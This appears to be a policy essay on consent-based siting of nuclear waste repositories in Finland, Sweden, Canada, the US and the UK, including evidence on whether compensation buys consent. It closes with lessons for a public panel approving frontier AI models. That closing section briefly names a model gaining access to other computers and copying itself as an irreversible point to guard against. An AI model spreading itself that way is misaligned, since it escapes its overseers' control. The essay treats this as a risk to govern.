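Finnish law has given the host municipality an absolute veto since 1987. Posiva, which is owned by Finland's nuclear power producers, studied several sites and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. Eurajoki's council agreed by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. Parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 in 2001, and the municipality has had no veto since.

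The operating licence runs to the end of 2070 and allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel about 430 metres down, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*. UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository* reports that Posiva still has to finish its tests and has not announced when burial will begin.

The government could grant the licence only if the nuclear safety regulator, STUK, supported it. The ministry asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline three times. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* attributes the delay partly to changes in Posiva's design, including a different clay around the canisters. STUK gave its approval on 4 August 2026 but must make another decision before burial can start, according to Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic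 din lume* (2026). Eurajoki therefore consented based on a preliminary safety assessment, and its council could not veto the project again when the design changed.

Swedish municipalities give their consent much later. SKB, the power companies' waste agency, first looked for volunteers in the north, but voters refused in Storuman in 1995 and in Malå in 1997. SKB then turned mainly to municipalities that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. Sweden's radiation safety authority endorsed the plan in 2018, although an environmental court wanted more evidence that the copper canisters would last. Östhammar's council had received both opinions when it voted 38 to 7 in favour in October 2020. The government approved the repository in 2022, and SKB started work on the site in January 2025. It expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s.

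Sweden's municipal veto is legally weaker than Finland's, because the government can override it if the project is nationally important and no better site exists. The government has never had to do so for a repository.

Both successes came in places where many people already worked in the nuclear industry and lived near its reactors, so they are weaker evidence that a community with no experience of a technology would accept it.

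### Canada

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the nuclear power companies set up under a 2002 law, promised to build a repository only where it had willing hosts. From 2010 it considered 22 communities. Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in northwestern Ontario, was one of the last two. There, 77% of voters in a local poll were in favour, and the council agreed in July 2024. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation closer to the proposed site, agreed that November to let the project move on to detailed study. The NWMO chose the site ten days later.

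The First Nation's agreement was not final approval. The First Nation announced that it would run its own regulatory assessment and approval process, according to *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026), a statement by We the Nuclear Free North, a group that opposes the project. The group adds that the chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which represents First Nations across the region, had unanimously opposed the repository in October 2024.

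The planned repository would store about 5.9 million bundles of used fuel and operate for about 160 years, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026). Federal agencies began a joint assessment in January 2026. But World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) reports that in June ministers named the repository as a candidate for special treatment under the Building Canada Act. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

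The government has said that once a project is listed, regulators consider how it should go ahead rather than whether it should. We the Nuclear Free North fears that listing the repository would end the full assessment and guarantee approval. The government has not yet decided whether to list it, but the hosts agreed when a full assessment was still to come, so cutting the assessment short would change what they agreed to.

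### The United States

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2002 Nevada used its legal right to object, and Congress used its power under the same law to overrule the state. Nevada kept opposing the project, and the Obama administration stopped it in 2010. In 2012 a federal commission recommended consent-based siting. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law designates, as KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) notes.

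In January 2026 the Trump administration invited governors to bid for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine waste disposal with fuel production, reactors and data centres. It received 28 applications from 26 states and signed non-binding memorandums with five of those states in July, according to POWER's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026). On 1 December the Department of Energy began drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, but none is final and Idaho says it is still negotiating, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). Congress would also have to approve any new disposal site, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026).

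Governors have given most of the consent so far. West Virginia signed a memorandum in September, and its officials had proposed a site near the historic town of Harpers Ferry. Residents learned the details when a newspaper obtained the records. The governor called the report "fake news", then withdrew the state within days (nuclear-news, *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out*, 2026). In New Mexico, by contrast, local governments invited a company to store spent fuel, and in 2023 the state passed a law to stop it. Consent-based siting needs a rule for which level of government can consent, and the new American programme doesn't have a clear one.

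How the programme is described also matters, because people can't consent to something they haven't noticed. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) presents the states as hosts for modernising the fuel cycle. According to Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the programme of playing down what he takes to be its main purpose, nuclear waste.

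### The United Kingdom

Britain's first attempt failed because two councils disagreed. On 30 January 2013, leaders of Copeland, the borough that includes the Sellafield nuclear site, voted 6 to 1 to continue the search, but Cumbria County Council's cabinet voted 7 to 3 to stop. The government had promised to continue only if both agreed, so the search ended there.

Under a 2018 policy, councils, residents and local organisations form community partnerships. Each area gets up to £1 million a year for local projects while it takes part, and more once deep drilling begins. The councils can withdraw at any time before a "test of public support", which could be a referendum, consultation or poll.

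Parts of west Cumbria are the only candidates left for the UK's repository since Lincolnshire County Council withdrew in 2025. The waste agency recommended where to drill in May 2026, but the minister had not decided by late November, according to *What next for UK’s nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026). One local councillor feared that the community would "get frustrated and walk away". Environmental groups had already left one of the Cumbrian partnerships in July, according to *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026).

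| Country | Who can refuse | Until when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The municipality | The decision in principle (Eurajoki voted in 2000) | Posiva has a licence but has not begun burial |
| Sweden | The municipality, unless the government overrides it | Government approval (2022) | Construction is under way |
| Canada | The host communities, under the NWMO's own policy | Site selection for Ignace; Wabigoon Lake says it has a further decision to make | The government is considering special status |
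| United States | In practice, the governor | Not settled | Three host agreements are in draft |
| United Kingdom | Local councils, then the public in a test of support | The test of public support | The minister has yet to choose where to drill |

### Whether money buys consent

Most of these programmes pay their host communities. A Swiss survey suggested that payment could reduce local support, though economists had once assumed it could only help. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) used the survey to test the social researcher Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty.

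In 1993 the researchers interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that the Swiss authorities were considering for a store of low- and medium-level waste. When they asked whether residents would accept the store, 50.8% said yes. When they asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, only 24.6% said yes. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. Almost nobody who refused accepted a higher offer, which suggests that people weren't just holding out for more. A second survey of 206 residents elsewhere found that acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

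Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had crowded out public spirit. People who would have accepted the waste as a duty to their country didn't want to accept it for cash. Bolle contrasts this theory with a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people take a higher price as a sign that what they are getting is worth less. By that reasoning, a large payment could have made people think the waste store was dangerous. Few of the Swiss respondents said they had drawn this conclusion, but people don't always know why they changed their minds.

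Other evidence is mixed. Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling asked Nevadans about Yucca Mountain a few years before the Swiss survey and found that tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year hardly changed support. In a Swedish experiment in 2008, a small payment cut the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52% to 30%, but had no significant effect on men. The effect on women disappeared when they could give the money to charity. Studies of real blood drives have mostly found that rewards increase donations.

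Wolfenschiessen later voted for the repository, with compensation on offer. The survey therefore shows how people react to an unexpected offer in an interview, but is a poor guide to how they vote after a year or two of negotiation. The village's canton, Nidwalden, narrowly rejected the project in 1995 and rejected it again in 2002. Swiss legislators then abolished the cantons' veto over repositories, leaving opponents the option of a national referendum.

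Before SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, announced its choice of repository site, the power companies agreed to put up to 2 billion kronor into local development in the two finalist municipalities. The one that didn't get the repository would receive 75% of the money. This split made the payments look less like a bribe, because the agreement gave neither council a financial reason to compete for the waste.

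### Objections to local consent

A community's consent may not be free if it badly needs the money. Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over some 80 years, or roughly C$1,800 per resident per year. The town will also get a C$50 million research and visitor centre, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026). For a small town that has lost its main employers, refusing may not feel like a real option. But forbidding payment would be worse, because the town would take the risk for nothing. Britain partly addresses the pressure to accept by paying communities while they are still deciding and letting them keep what they have received if they withdraw.

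Local consent is harder to apply to neighbouring communities. Revell Lake, the Canadian site, is about 40 kilometres outside Ignace. *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent* (Speak, Sinclair and Bernauer, 2026) argues that all affected First Nations must agree, and reports that nearby ones say nobody consulted them. People along transport routes usually have no vote either. A campaigner in Utah cited their exposure when objecting to the state's bid, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*.

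But a larger electorate isn't automatically fairer. In both Cumbria and Nidwalden, people who lived further from the site blocked a project that the nearest community wanted to pursue. Someone has to draw the electorate's boundary before anyone can vote, and where they draw it can decide the result.

Refusing a repository also has a downside, because the waste already exists. The United States has more than 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel and other waste with no permanent disposal site, according to AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026), and some of it sits near cities, fault lines and flood plains. About 80% of Britain's most hazardous waste is already at Sellafield in Cumbria, and it would stay there above ground if Cumbria refused a repository. This is a good reason to find a site but a weaker reason to hurry, since fuel can stay in dry casks for decades.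 A repository also makes it easier to build new reactors, so a community that agrees to take existing waste may be helping to create more.

### What a panel on frontier AI could copy

Finland's separation of safety from consent would be the most valuable feature to copy. The repository needed both STUK's safety approval and Eurajoki's agreement, and neither could substitute for the other. An AI regulator could likewise reject a model before a panel met, and the panel could still refuse a model the regulator had approved. The panel then wouldn't have to settle the technical dispute by itself.

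The project should also have to wait for the regulator's response, as in Finland, where Posiva waited more than four and a half years for STUK's opinion. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could deploy its model if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve everything. However, STUK could judge a particular design in a particular rock against written criteria. No AI regulator has anything comparable yet, and blocking release until the regulator responds could stop safe models as well as dangerous ones.

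Staged approval would also transfer well to AI. A panel could set separate conditions for internal use, a trial with selected customers, general release and publication of the weights. Each stage should produce evidence for the next, as test drilling does, and the developer should have to wait until someone has reviewed that evidence before moving on.

For each stage, the panel should publish the point after which nobody can reverse the decision. The clearest example is releasing the weights, and a less obvious one is giving a model enough access to other computers that it might copy itself there. The panel should vote as late as possible before such a point, when the safety evidence is nearly complete, as Östhammar did. If it has to vote early, it should vote again after any major change to the model or its safeguards, a right Eurajoki did not have when Posiva changed the clay.

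A right to withdraw consent would mean little unless someone could use it. The panel could give the regulator standing instructions to halt a trial under certain conditions, or reconvene before an approval expires. Money for independent advisers would help at every stage.

### What it could not copy

Repository agencies can search for a willing host without imposing the site on communities that refuse. If each of ten communities independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 89%. Sweden's SKB could therefore accept two refusals and still find a site. With a catastrophic AI risk, the same search would lead to the unilateralist's curse, because a developer that found one willing country out of ten would also expose the other nine to the risk.

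People also can't move away from a risk of human extinction, as they can from a waste repository. Someone in Eurajoki who voted no can reduce their risk by moving, though moving is a burden. That option makes it easier to justify binding a minority to a local majority's decision.

Compensation on the scale of a host agreement would be impossible, because paying everyone in the world what Ignace receives per resident would cost about C$14 trillion a year. Governments could share the profits of AI through taxes, but they should settle this before the panel meets. The Swiss survey suggests that if a developer offered the public a dividend in return for approval, some panel members would see it as a bribe and others as a warning that the risk is high.

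An AI panel couldn't copy the slow pace either. At the recent rate, about 34 new leading AI models could have appeared while STUK reviewed Posiva's licence application. Eurajoki also had twenty years of experience with reactors before it voted, and a repository stays much the same after approval. An AI panel would have to judge an unfamiliar system that its developer may replace within weeks.

Some uses of AI do put only a limited group of people at risk. A city could volunteer to test AI control of its water supply, negotiate the terms, and switch back to human operators if it changed its mind. Local consent would work there much as it does for a repository, as long as a failure could not spread beyond the city.
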